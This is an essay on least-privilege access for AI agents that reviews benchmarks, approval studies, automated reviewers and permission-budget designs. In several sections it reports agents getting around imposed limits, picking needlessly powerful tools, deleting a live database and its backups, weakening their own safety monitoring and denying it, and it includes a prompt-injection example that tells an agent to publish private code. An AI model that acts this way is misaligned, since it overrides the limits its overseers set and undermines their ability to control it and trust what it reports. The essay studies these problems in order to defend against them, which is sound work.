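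Both values are very high, but they show only that a person and a model interpreted routine requests in much the same way. Nobody ran the tasks, so if the expert and the model both forgot that a report needed figures from a second system, they would have agreed on a list that didn't work.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents. The test is to remove an action and run the task again. A person who only reads the request could easily miss a dependency that this test would reveal.

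The 20 disputed decisions are also the closest thing to a comparison of people and models on the same tasks. There were ten human errors and eight model errors, which suggests similar ability, but the human errors all came from one person, who also decided which side was right. Noyan's first limits for each department, based on the company's written policy, also failed to cover 46 needs in the invented requests, although Noyan decided that some of those requests should not be allowed.

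No study appears to have run the same new tasks with permission lists written by people and by models. Phone users predicted app permissions much less accurately than these models predicted office permissions, but the phone users knew little about the apps and, unlike the models, didn't have a written request and a list of 15 permissions to choose from. The evidence therefore doesn't show that models write better lists than people do, but models can write one for every task, which is their clearest advantage.

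### What training can improve

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that training a model to grant permissions helps a lot, which suggests that the difficulty does not lie only in the tasks. The researchers used existing skills to generate tasks, each with a procedure that named the tools and files needed at every step. A stronger model followed these procedures and delegated some of the steps to subagents. The researchers kept 2,871 runs that passed a check by a language model, removed the procedures, and trained two smaller models on them. The trained models thus had to choose permissions based only on the task and the available files.

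On ClawArena-Team, the larger of the two models raised its precision from 59.9% to 73.3% for tools and from 35.4% to 59.5% for files. It also completed 56.6% of the tasks, up from 45.0%, so the narrower grants apparently didn't prevent subagents from doing their work. Claude Fable 5 had lower file precision, at 49.2%, but completed many more tasks.

The researchers also trained the same model on equal amounts of data about tool use or general teamwork between agents, and file precision fell to between 22% and 24%. Practice at doing tasks doesn't seem to teach a model what to withhold, which may be why the strongest models in the original ClawArena-Team test were not much more precise than the others.

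An agent's choice of tools also affects how much access it uses. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 models that could choose between more and less powerful tools. Most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, and many did so more readily after a failure. A list of permissions that is long enough for a careful agent may therefore seem too short when another agent switches to a broader tool after its first error.

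Training can also change these habits. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, penalised a small model during training when its actions went beyond what the task justified. The share of test runs with such actions fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, while the share that succeeded safely rose from 64% to 98%. The model also did well on types of task missing from its training. However, all the tasks came from the same simulated environment, and Tu and Tu selected the best of three trained versions. On a smaller test, the other two succeeded safely in about 86% of runs, compared with nearly 98% for the selected version.

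### What a written task leaves out

Noyan argues that agents make least privilege practical for individual tasks. Organisations give people permissions by role because nobody has time to change them for every assignment. An agent's assignment arrives as text, so a program can choose the permissions in a fraction of a second. In Noyan's test, department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access an agent would have had with all 15 permissions. Adding the small model raised this to 84.4%. But these figures also count the removal of permissions that a task needs, and 23% of the tasks lacked at least one needed permission.

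Other results support the claim that prediction from text can be fast and fairly accurate. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes a program that matches requests with tool descriptions and selects at most ten of 3,176 tools. It found every tool a task needed about 91% of the time and took 17 milliseconds. If a task needed only two tools, a selection of ten would have a precision of 20%, but it would still be far narrower than access to all the tools. The program knew the whole catalogue in advance, and the test requests were synthetic.

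El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, found that models became worse at matching tasks with scopes (permissions) as the number of required scopes increased. Some decline is likely even if a model judges each scope equally well.

The main objection to Noyan's argument is that a written task usually states a goal but not the steps to reach it. Noyan's first study acknowledges this with the example of an agent investigating an alert. The agent may seem to need only permission to read the ticket, but the ticket leads it to a code repository, and it has to run the code to reproduce the bug. A program given only the original request must either withhold the later permissions and stop the work, or grant them for every complicated request, which could bring back most of the access that came with the role.

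Noyan's dataset is based on the assumption that tasks don't expand in this way. Permissions were therefore missing on 21% and 11% of the test tasks even though the requests were supposed to contain enough information. These shares would probably be higher for open-ended work.

Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) discusses tasks that tell an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, where the operations appear in the file but not in the request. It suggests that the agent find out what the file says before submitting the task for authorisation. A predictor could then write a better list of permissions, provided that someone checks the instructions, since an attacker may have written them.

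Other information, such as which repository contains the fault behind a failing build, may become available only after the agent has done part of the work. Investigators could measure how much of the error comes from this by having a model list the needed permissions three times: from the request alone, after looking at the files, and after seeing a record of the completed work. Errors that remained in the third list would be due to the model rather than to missing information. Permissions that appeared only in the third list would be ones the model could not predict in advance, though a better model might have predicted some of them.

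A model could still estimate the chance that the fault is in another repository. If its estimates were accurate, the user could use them to weigh the harm of granting access against the harm of withholding it. But *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), which proposes that a language model write the permissions for each new task, warns that a model with no way to detect when it lacks information may confidently approve a dangerous list of permissions.

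## What changes when a more capable agent does unforeseen work

A list of permissions has to cover the whole job, and more capable agents take on longer jobs. A longer job usually needs more permissions, so people have more chances to forget one. A capable agent can also do more with each permission it holds, which makes an unnecessary one more dangerous. If a permission is missing, the agent may find another permitted way to do the work, so the omission matters less. But it may use the same skill to get around limits that somebody set on purpose.

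### More permissions to foresee

Suppose a grantor has a 98% chance of foreseeing each needed permission, and the omissions are independent. The chance of foreseeing all n is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 67% for 20 permissions and 13% for 100. On average, only two of the 100 would be missing, so recall would still be 98%. To have a 90% chance of covering all 100, the grantor would need about a 99.9% chance of foreseeing each one. Leading models are far from this, since they often left out permissions even for a single task on AuthBench.

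The calculation may exaggerate the problem, because people tend to miss permissions in groups. Someone who forgets that a job involves a second repository will forget the permissions to read it, change it and run its tests. If the 100 permissions form 20 groups of five, and the person granting them foresees or misses each group as a whole, the chance of foreseeing all 100 is again 67%.

Longer work doesn't necessarily need more permissions. An agent that edits one repository 500 times needs no more permissions than one that edits it once. The permissions are harder to predict when longer work leads to new resources or new kinds of operation. For example, an agent asked to find out why customers are leaving might discover which records it has to read only as it investigates.

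### More than one way to do a task

The calculation assumes that a job has one fixed list of needs. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the usual way of doing a task is blocked. Their test, Boundary-Bench, takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, including compiling a program and recovering lost changes to code. They tested 12 AI models, each paired with software that lets it run commands, and ran every task three times at each of three policy levels.

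At the loosest level, the agent had administrator rights, could reach any website and could change any file. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the agent to a list of 205 internet domains that developers commonly use, and let it change files only in its workspace and a few other folders. The operating system enforced these limits. Nobody told the agents about them, so an agent found out about a limit when a command failed with an ordinary error message.

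Under the strictest policy, the success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 12 combinations, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

Some of these failures were unavoidable, because seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required changes to protected folders, and one required a file available only from a blocked website. When the investigators ran the benchmark's own reference solutions under that policy, 50 still worked. For another 32 tasks, they wrote a different solution that stayed within the limits.

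The 32 rewritten solutions show that a task can have several sets of required permissions. In one task, the agent must find the best move in a picture of a chess position. The reference solution uses administrator rights to install a chess program. The rewritten solution instead checks each legal move for checkmate, and it keeps the code libraries it needs in the agent's own workspace. An administrator who granted access to the workspace but withheld administrator rights would have missed a permission only if the agent used the reference solution.

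Some reference solutions also used permissions the task didn't need. One task is to summarize log files by date, and its reference solution first downloads standard text tools from a website that the policy blocks. The rewritten solution skips the download and needs no internet access. Someone who chose permissions by tracing the reference solution would have granted internet access unnecessarily.

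A grant is therefore sufficient if it contains at least one of the task's required sets and the agent can find the route that uses that set. Having several possible routes improves the result of the compounding calculation. If a job could be done by three routes, each needing a separate set of 100 permissions, and the grantor had a 98% chance of foreseeing each permission, the chance of covering at least one route in full would be about 35%, compared with 13% for a single route. Real routes usually share permissions, so the improvement would normally be smaller.

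Agents often found another route themselves. The table separates the tasks whose reference solution still worked from those that needed a different one.

| Tasks | Success under the loosest policy | Success under the strictest policy | Average cost compared with the loosest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whose reference solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

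On the 32 tasks, agents kept about 78% of their original success rate but cost more than two and a half times as much. To examine the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt two tasks 100 times under both the loosest and the strictest policy. Under the strictest policy, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling its tools from source code. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

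A workaround can also produce a slightly different result from what the user wanted. In a statistics task, agents installed the necessary program in their own workspaces and nearly always calculated the right answers. But other software couldn't find the program there, so every attempt failed the final checks.

The study gives only limited evidence that more capable models cope better with missing permissions. Grok 4.5 completed more tasks than GPT-5.6 Luna under the loosest policy and lost less under the strictest. But Grok 4.5's loss was 7.1 points in Grok Build and 13.9 in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. An agent's ability to find another way to complete a task therefore depends on the software as well as the model.

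Agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that ended unusually early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. An employee who lacks a permission usually complains, but an agent may carry on until it runs out of time or delivers something wrong. The grantor may then blame the agent and never learn that a permission was missing.

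Records of refused actions would help, but a refusal doesn't prove that the task needed the permission. Even on the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked, 14.4% of runs under the strictest policy included at least one refused action.

### What an agent can do with an extra permission

An agent that is good at finding other ways to do a task can also do more with a permission than the permission's name suggests. In another Boundary-Bench task, the agent must set up a server that users can log in to. The reference solution creates a user account and runs the login service with administrator rights. The rewritten solution builds its own login service in the workspace, which accepts the expected user even though the computer has no such account. Someone who lets an agent write files and run programs in one folder might not expect it to be able to do this.

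Unnecessary access is more dangerous when an agent can use it without help. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, a company that car-rental businesses relied on for software. An agent working on the company's test system reportedly acted on the live system instead and deleted the company's database and backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also discusses a database deletion, and points out that the agent needed no further capability to delete the backup after deleting the live data.

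The same work cites an account of a year of agent deployments inside an organisation. Agents with narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends setting read and write access separately. An agent can read widely enough to prepare a proposal, and a separate identity with narrow write access can carry it out after approval. Broad read access makes forgotten read permissions less likely, but it isn't suitable for all data. In the GitHub attack described in the first section, reading private repositories was the dangerous part.

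The cost rule shows how these effects combine. Let q be the chance that the agent finds another route, c the extra cost of that route and L the loss if the work fails. The cost of withholding a needed permission is then

C_under = q × c + (1 − q) × L.

If c is 5, L is 100 and q is 78%, roughly the share of success that agents kept on the 32 tasks, then C_under falls from 100 to about 26. If the harm from a needless grant is still 2, the grantor should grant a permission when the chance of needing it exceeds about 7%, instead of 2%. If the agent can also do three times as much harm with a needless permission, the threshold rises to about 19%.

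A more capable agent should therefore often receive fewer just-in-case permissions, even though its longer jobs make an incomplete grant more likely. The exception is work that can be done in only one way, like the seven impossible tasks, because q is then zero and a missing permission does as much harm as before.

### Choosing stronger tools than the task needs

An unnecessary permission does less harm if the agent doesn't use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* introduces ToolPrivBench, a test that measures how often agents avoid using such permissions. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools that can each complete the task, but three have more power than the task needs. An agent has five turns, and the weaker tools may return a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

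Six of the 11 models used a stronger tool too early, before trying all the weaker ones, in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%, while two small models exceeded 50%. More capable models may therefore do this less often, but size alone doesn't explain the results, since the large Qwen3.5-397B was among the six.

Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only five scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. The administrators who granted every database privilege after a vague refusal made a similar mistake, but they didn't know which narrow privilege would work, while the agents had sufficient tools they hadn't tried.

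Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce early use of stronger tools. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% of scenarios in one model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Training aimed at this behavior worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They ran the same scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its type of access and a "privilege cost" from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The tool that uses the normal personnel system is rated 3, and one that edits the database directly and skips the usual checks is rated 8.

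The privilege labels reduced early use of stronger tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels about response times didn't reduce it on any model, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege.

But for most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of stronger tools. For Qwen3.5-397B, early use fell by 19.3 points, while use after trying all three weaker tools rose by 15.1 points. This later use was also unnecessary, because every weaker tool worked on the second attempt. A better measure is the share of scenarios completed without any stronger tool, which for this model was 18.8% without help and 51.1% with both the labels and an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after errors.

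Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios without help. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised completion to 32.0%, and the model still rarely used stronger tools. An agent that avoids stronger tools can therefore still fail at a task that its weaker tools could have completed.

In these tests, the grantor allowed the agents to use all six tools, which was more access than the task needed. The agents used the extra access without breaking any rule, so their logs would overstate what the task needed. Logs may therefore become a less reliable basis for narrowing permissions as agents do more of an organisation's work.

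### Instructions that don't say what to act on

A user may also have a limit in mind without stating it. Ji and colleagues studied this in July 2026 with 69 kinds of task from software operations, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one. The correct action stayed the same.

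They tested five combinations of models and software, with requests for approval switched off. When an agent acted, it crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, either by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task required. (The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, but the share of all runs was 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often took no action.)

The agents' success depended most on how clearly the instruction identified the target. When it fully identified the target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Vague wording about the action reduced the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. How much damage a mistake could do made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of those on shared systems, and they were correct about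 equally often.

A narrower permission could have prevented many of these mistakes, for example by allowing the agent to delete only one branch. But to write it, the user would have needed the same fact that was missing from the instruction, which in this example is which branch was obsolete. A user who expects the agent to find that out has to grant access to several branches so that the agent can delete one.

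Some agents asked the user which target they meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs with one kind of software and 44.5% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. DeepSeek-v4 acted most often and had the highest shares of both correct runs (36.8%) and runs that crossed a boundary (46.3%). It would look like the best choice if agents were compared only on completed tasks.

These results may not apply to stronger models, since two of the three models tested were small. The tests also accepted only one correct action for each task, so they may have counted a few defensible choices as mistakes.

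### Limits that were badly predicted and limits that agents ignored

When an agent gets around a limit, the person who set it may have overlooked something the task needed, or may have meant to stop exactly what the agent did. One Boundary-Bench task runs a language model whose files normally come from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The strictest policy blocks that site, so the rewritten solution downloads the same files from a storage site that the policy allows.

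Suppose a company's agent does the same. If the company left Hugging Face off the list because nobody expected the agent to need it, the detour is useful. If the company wanted to keep unapproved models off its computers, the detour defeats the purpose of the limit, even though the policy allowed every connection. The agent's actions are the same in both cases, so an investigator has to know why the company set the limit to judge the detour.

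An agent can also respond improperly to a limit that the user predicted badly. If a build fails because of a fault in a repository that the user forgot to include, the agent can report this and stop. If it instead gets in with a password it found in a file, the user's prediction was still wrong, but the agent has also ignored the limit. A more accurate grant would have avoided this incident, but it would not have prevented the same behavior if the user had excluded the repository on purpose.

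Agents may not treat a written limit as binding. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models instructions for a type of work, including what the agent was and wasn't allowed to do, and asked them to choose tools for a request. The models chose at least one tool outside the smallest suitable set in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases. These figures probably overstate how often they broke the written limits, because a tool can be unnecessary without being forbidden, and a task can have more than one suitable set. The models also named the tools without using them.

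Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably more restrained, though their evidence is mixed. GPT-5.4 failed this test more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (66.6% against 59.3%), but only because the failures include missing or unreadable answers. It chose unnecessary tools less often, in 43.8% of cases against 58.8%. The larger Claude and Gemini models also chose fewer unnecessary tools than the smaller ones. But in a separate test, where models picked one set of instructions from a library, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini, mostly by picking instructions that allowed too much. More capable models seem somewhat more restrained, but even the best often chose more than they needed.

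In October 2026, two leading AI companies reported that their agents had got around limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around restrictions. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it. These reports describe selected incidents rather than a sample of all the work the companies' agents do, so they can't show how common the behaviour is.

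The monitoring was there to watch agents whatever the task required, so a better forecast of the task's needs would not have stopped them from weakening it. Investigators who counted every evaded limit as a missing permission would therefore underestimate how well people predict needs. An administrator who made the same mistake might grant the access and so remove a correct limit.

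## Granting permissions while the work proceeds

A user who can't foresee where the cause of a build failure lies could decide on access after the agent finds it. Recent international guidance on AI agents recommends limiting an agent to the permissions its current task needs, adjusting them as the task evolves, and requiring explicit approval for any increase. Several designs work this way, but all of them still require people to decide something before the work starts.

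### Permissions that end with a subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that sits between a coding agent and its tools. In one example, the agent has to add a time limit to one file of a program and carry the change over to a second file. Before the agent starts, someone writes a contract that lists the files and tests it can use from the beginning, the further access it may request, the events that end each grant, and anything that is always forbidden.

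The agent is allowed to request the second file. When it does, PORTICO issues a temporary pass to read and edit that file, and cancels the pass when the relevant tests succeed. The agent can't extend a pass by claiming to need it longer, because PORTICO responds only to trusted events, such as a test it ran itself or a person's approval.

Whoever writes the contract still has to foresee that the agent might need the second file, because PORTICO, like a fixed list, refuses requests for anything the contract doesn't offer. But a permission that ends with its subtask does less harm than one that lasts for the whole job, so under the cost rule the contract can offer more permissions that the task may not need.

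Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO on 37 coding tasks, most of which needed access beyond the starting list, and ran each task five times. With the starting permissions alone, the agent completed 21% of the runs. With temporary grants it completed 161 of 185 (87%), compared with 180 (97%) under a broader fixed list that was the same for every task. About 8% of the runs with the fixed list exceeded the task's limits, while none of the runs with PORTICO did. However, PORTICO's contracts also defined what counted as a violation, so this result shows that PORTICO enforced the contracts, but not that the contracts set the right limits.

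The contract's author also has to predict when the agent will stop needing a permission. In 42 further runs on real software projects, agents completed every task when they kept their temporary permissions but only 31 when PORTICO withdrew them. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to regain it, and some agents didn't ask for it again. Withdrawing permissions did stop agents from using old ones. When agents tried to reread a file after the subtask had ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while a version that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten.

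### Authorising the exact operations in a request

*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, which derives an agent's permissions from the user's words. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. An OAuth scope could allow transfers but couldn't express this amount.

With PAuth, both banks receive the signed text of the request. A language model at each bank translates it into a short program, and ordinary software uses the program to work out which operation that bank should expect. Chase expects a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000. If the balance is $1,200, Citi signs that figure so that the agent can't alter it. Chase checks the signature, calculates the amount and accepts a payment of exactly $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase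 asks the user first.

With PAuth, nobody has to choose a scope or know the balance in advance, but the user has to describe the task completely. In a test of 100 tasks, 71 ran as originally worded without any question to the user. The other 29 left out details or referred to information elsewhere. One told the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" of a chat service. After these requests were rewritten to include the missing information, such as the names of the two channels, all 100 tasks ran without a question. PAuth also stopped all 634 operations that didn't belong to the tasks.

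Under this system, the user has to foresee what to put in the request instead of which permissions to list. That works much better for a payment, which the user can describe exactly, than for a failing build, where a complete request would have to specify the repair. Every service involved also has to adopt the system and read the user's request, which may contain private information.

When PAuth stops an operation, it prompts the user to allow or deny the operation. An incomplete request therefore leads to more prompts, and the protection depends on how carefully people answer them.

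### How carefully people approve requests

Asking for approval during the work requires the least foresight, since someone only has to decide in advance which kinds of action need approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

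These rates don't prove that people were careless. If one request in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. Anthropic says most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. The difference could be a sign of inattention, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

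A better test is to insert a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people pay less attention as requests accumulate. (Some of this decline may have another cause, since people who approve everything quickly probably also get through more requests.)

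The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval in its own product. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, but they saw only 18 requests. Together, the two studies suggest that people can review a short list of actions moderately well and a long one badly.

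Frequent requests can also lead people to grant broad permissions again. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A user who does this to avoid interruptions has made a standing grant much like a wildcard in a cloud policy.

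### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the default mode on every plan. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run without review. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results of earlier actions, where an attacker could have hidden instructions.

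Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. These cases also include only overreach that an employee refused or that someone noticed later, so subtler cases may be missing. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

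In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave more room for this kind of error. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for software operations that deliberately omit the exact target, the risk or how much the action may affect. The agent made 253 changes, and 81% of those that went beyond the intended limits took effect. One reason is that 36.8% of all the changes were edits to project files, which the reviewer didn't check. Among the changes it did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues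 stress that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the requests were much more ambiguous than ordinary ones.

The reviewer may have had no way to know the right answer. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They found that 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit.

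Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request, naming the part of the system, the owner and the software component the agent could affect. They resubmitted the same actions to the reviewers. The table compares the results with those of the earlier tests.

| Test | Agent | Overreach missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
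| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests (reviewed actions only) | Claude Code | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
| | Codex | 20–26% | 3% |
| | Qwen Code | 20% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, while using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When all the tasks were repeated with the limits stated, the agents proposed no overreaching actions in 384 runs.

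The added sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were always correct and complete, whereas a real user would have to think of them. But the sentences didn't name individual files or jobs, and eight different ones were enough for all 128 tasks. A user may well be able to say "only my own files in the test system" without knowing which files the agent will find there. Writing such a sentence takes much less foresight than listing permissions, though the tasks came from only four families of routine work.

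Some errors remained even when limits were clear. Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A reviewer that weighs authorisation against harm can approve an action that breaks a limit the user has stated.

All these tests cover only actions that an agent proposed. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five protection systems, including auto mode, on actions that the agent had not proposed. Some were necessary for the task and others were not, so the paper could measure both excess and missing permissions without relying on records of use. Two systems allowed almost the same amount of unnecessary access, weighted by harm, but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. Stricter limits therefore don't have to make an agent less useful. However, one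 of the five systems was strict partly because it refused actions that the tasks entitled the agent to take.

### A budget for extra permissions

PORTICO treats every permission in its contract as equally easy to obtain. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a design that makes some permissions harder to obtain than others. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more from the envelope, a larger set that its owner chooses in advance. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and some permissions use more of it than others. The organisation's security staff also set a ceiling, which forbids certain permissions and combinations regardless of the budget.

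In the worked example, a user owns a public repository, contributes to another public one, and has 48 private repositories. The agent's baseline lets it read the issues in the two public repositories. Its envelope lets it read and change the code in all 50. The ceiling forbids deleting repositories and changing their settings. It also forbids any single session from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out, because the three together let an attacker steal secrets.

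The price of borrowed permissions depends on their power and on how close the session is to the forbidden combination. Reading a repository has a power of 1 and writing to it a power of 3. If φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present, the cost per minute is

cost = (total power of borrowed permissions) / (1 − φ).

The user asks the agent to fix a failing build in their own public repository. Anyone can post an issue there, so the baseline already includes untrusted text, and φ is 1/3. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository lets the agent send information out, which raises φ to 2/3, so reading and writing together use 4 / (1/3) = 12 units a minute.

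The agent first borrows read access for six minutes to find the fault, which costs 9 units. It then adds write access for another six minutes, at 14 units a minute because repeated requests carry a surcharge, and returns both permissions when it finishes. The total is 93 units from a budget of 600. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240, so the agent saves budget by finding out what it needs before it asks for more.

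In a second task, the agent summarises issues in the other public repository, and one issue contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent begins requesting one private repository a minute. The price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the agent can't afford the ninth repository. The owner then sees a single request for 22 private repositories, which is obviously strange for a summary of issues. When the agent tries to publish the code, the ceiling blocks it. The block remains after the borrowed permissions have expired, because the agent may remember what it read.

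The owner only has to foresee the widest set of repositories that any task could justify, not which one a particular task will need. But people still have to decide how much of the budget each kind of access uses and label each tool correctly. If someone labels a tool that can send messages as harmless, the agent could complete the forbidden combination undetected. The budget limits how much an agent can reach and for how long, but not the harm it does, since an agent could leak a secret within seconds. Still, a budget limits accumulated actions, which approving each action separately does not. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of such limits as one of the two main gaps in current methods of authorising agents.

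Nobody has tested the design yet. The figures come from a short simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues chose its values to illustrate the design. They say it is an open question whether agents would respond to the prices. In the experiment where tools carried a "privilege cost" label, the labels mainly delayed the use of stronger tools for most models, which gives limited grounds for optimism. An enforced budget might work better than a label, since an agent that ignores the prices eventually loses its borrowed permissions.

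### Are forbidden outcomes easier to list than needs?

The main argument for ceilings is that people know what they want to prevent even when they don't know how the work will go. Before a company knows what its agent's next job will be, it can decide that the agent must never delete backups. The rule also applies to every later task, whereas a list of needed permissions has to change with each one. In the PocketOS incident, such a rule would have protected the backups whatever the agent was trying to do.

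Anthropic has added a ceiling of this kind to auto mode. The reviewer is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

A ceiling also stops legitimate work, as Noyan's bans on pairs of permissions and Boundary-Bench's strictest policy did. The elastic design has the same problem. Suppose the agent fixing the build discovers that the fault is in a private library. It can read and correct the library, but it can then no longer change the public repository, because it has combined private data with untrusted text. If the repair needs changes in both places, the owner has to make an exception. So people can set a ceiling without predicting how each task will go, but they need to know that no important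 task requires what they forbid.

A list of prohibitions can also be incomplete, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that nobody may notice what is missing. It is therefore safer to add a ceiling to a narrow grant than to replace the grant with a ceiling.

In AmPermBench's ambiguous requests, almost all the overreach broke rules that nobody had stated. The benchmark omits those rules by design, so the results don't show how often real users forget them. But participants in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask" over "never", so people don't seem to have many absolute prohibitions in mind, at least for everyday tasks.

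Prohibitions that are easy to state can also be hard to enforce. To enforce "Don't leak confidential information", software would have to recognise confidential information and every way of sending it. A ban on one command is much easier to enforce, but an agent may achieve the same result another way. In the test by Ji and colleagues, agents that couldn't find the usual command for deleting old files edited the records of those files directly, and the reviewer didn't check such edits. Similarly, Anthropic's auto mode sets aside users' standing rules that would let an agent run any code. Anthropic keeps a list of such rules, but says that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

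Ceilings work best for outcomes that are wrong in nearly every task and that software can detect from the resource and the operation alone. Deleting a company's backups is a good example. Deleting a colleague's files is harder, because the software has to check who owns each file and whether the colleague asked for help deleting them.
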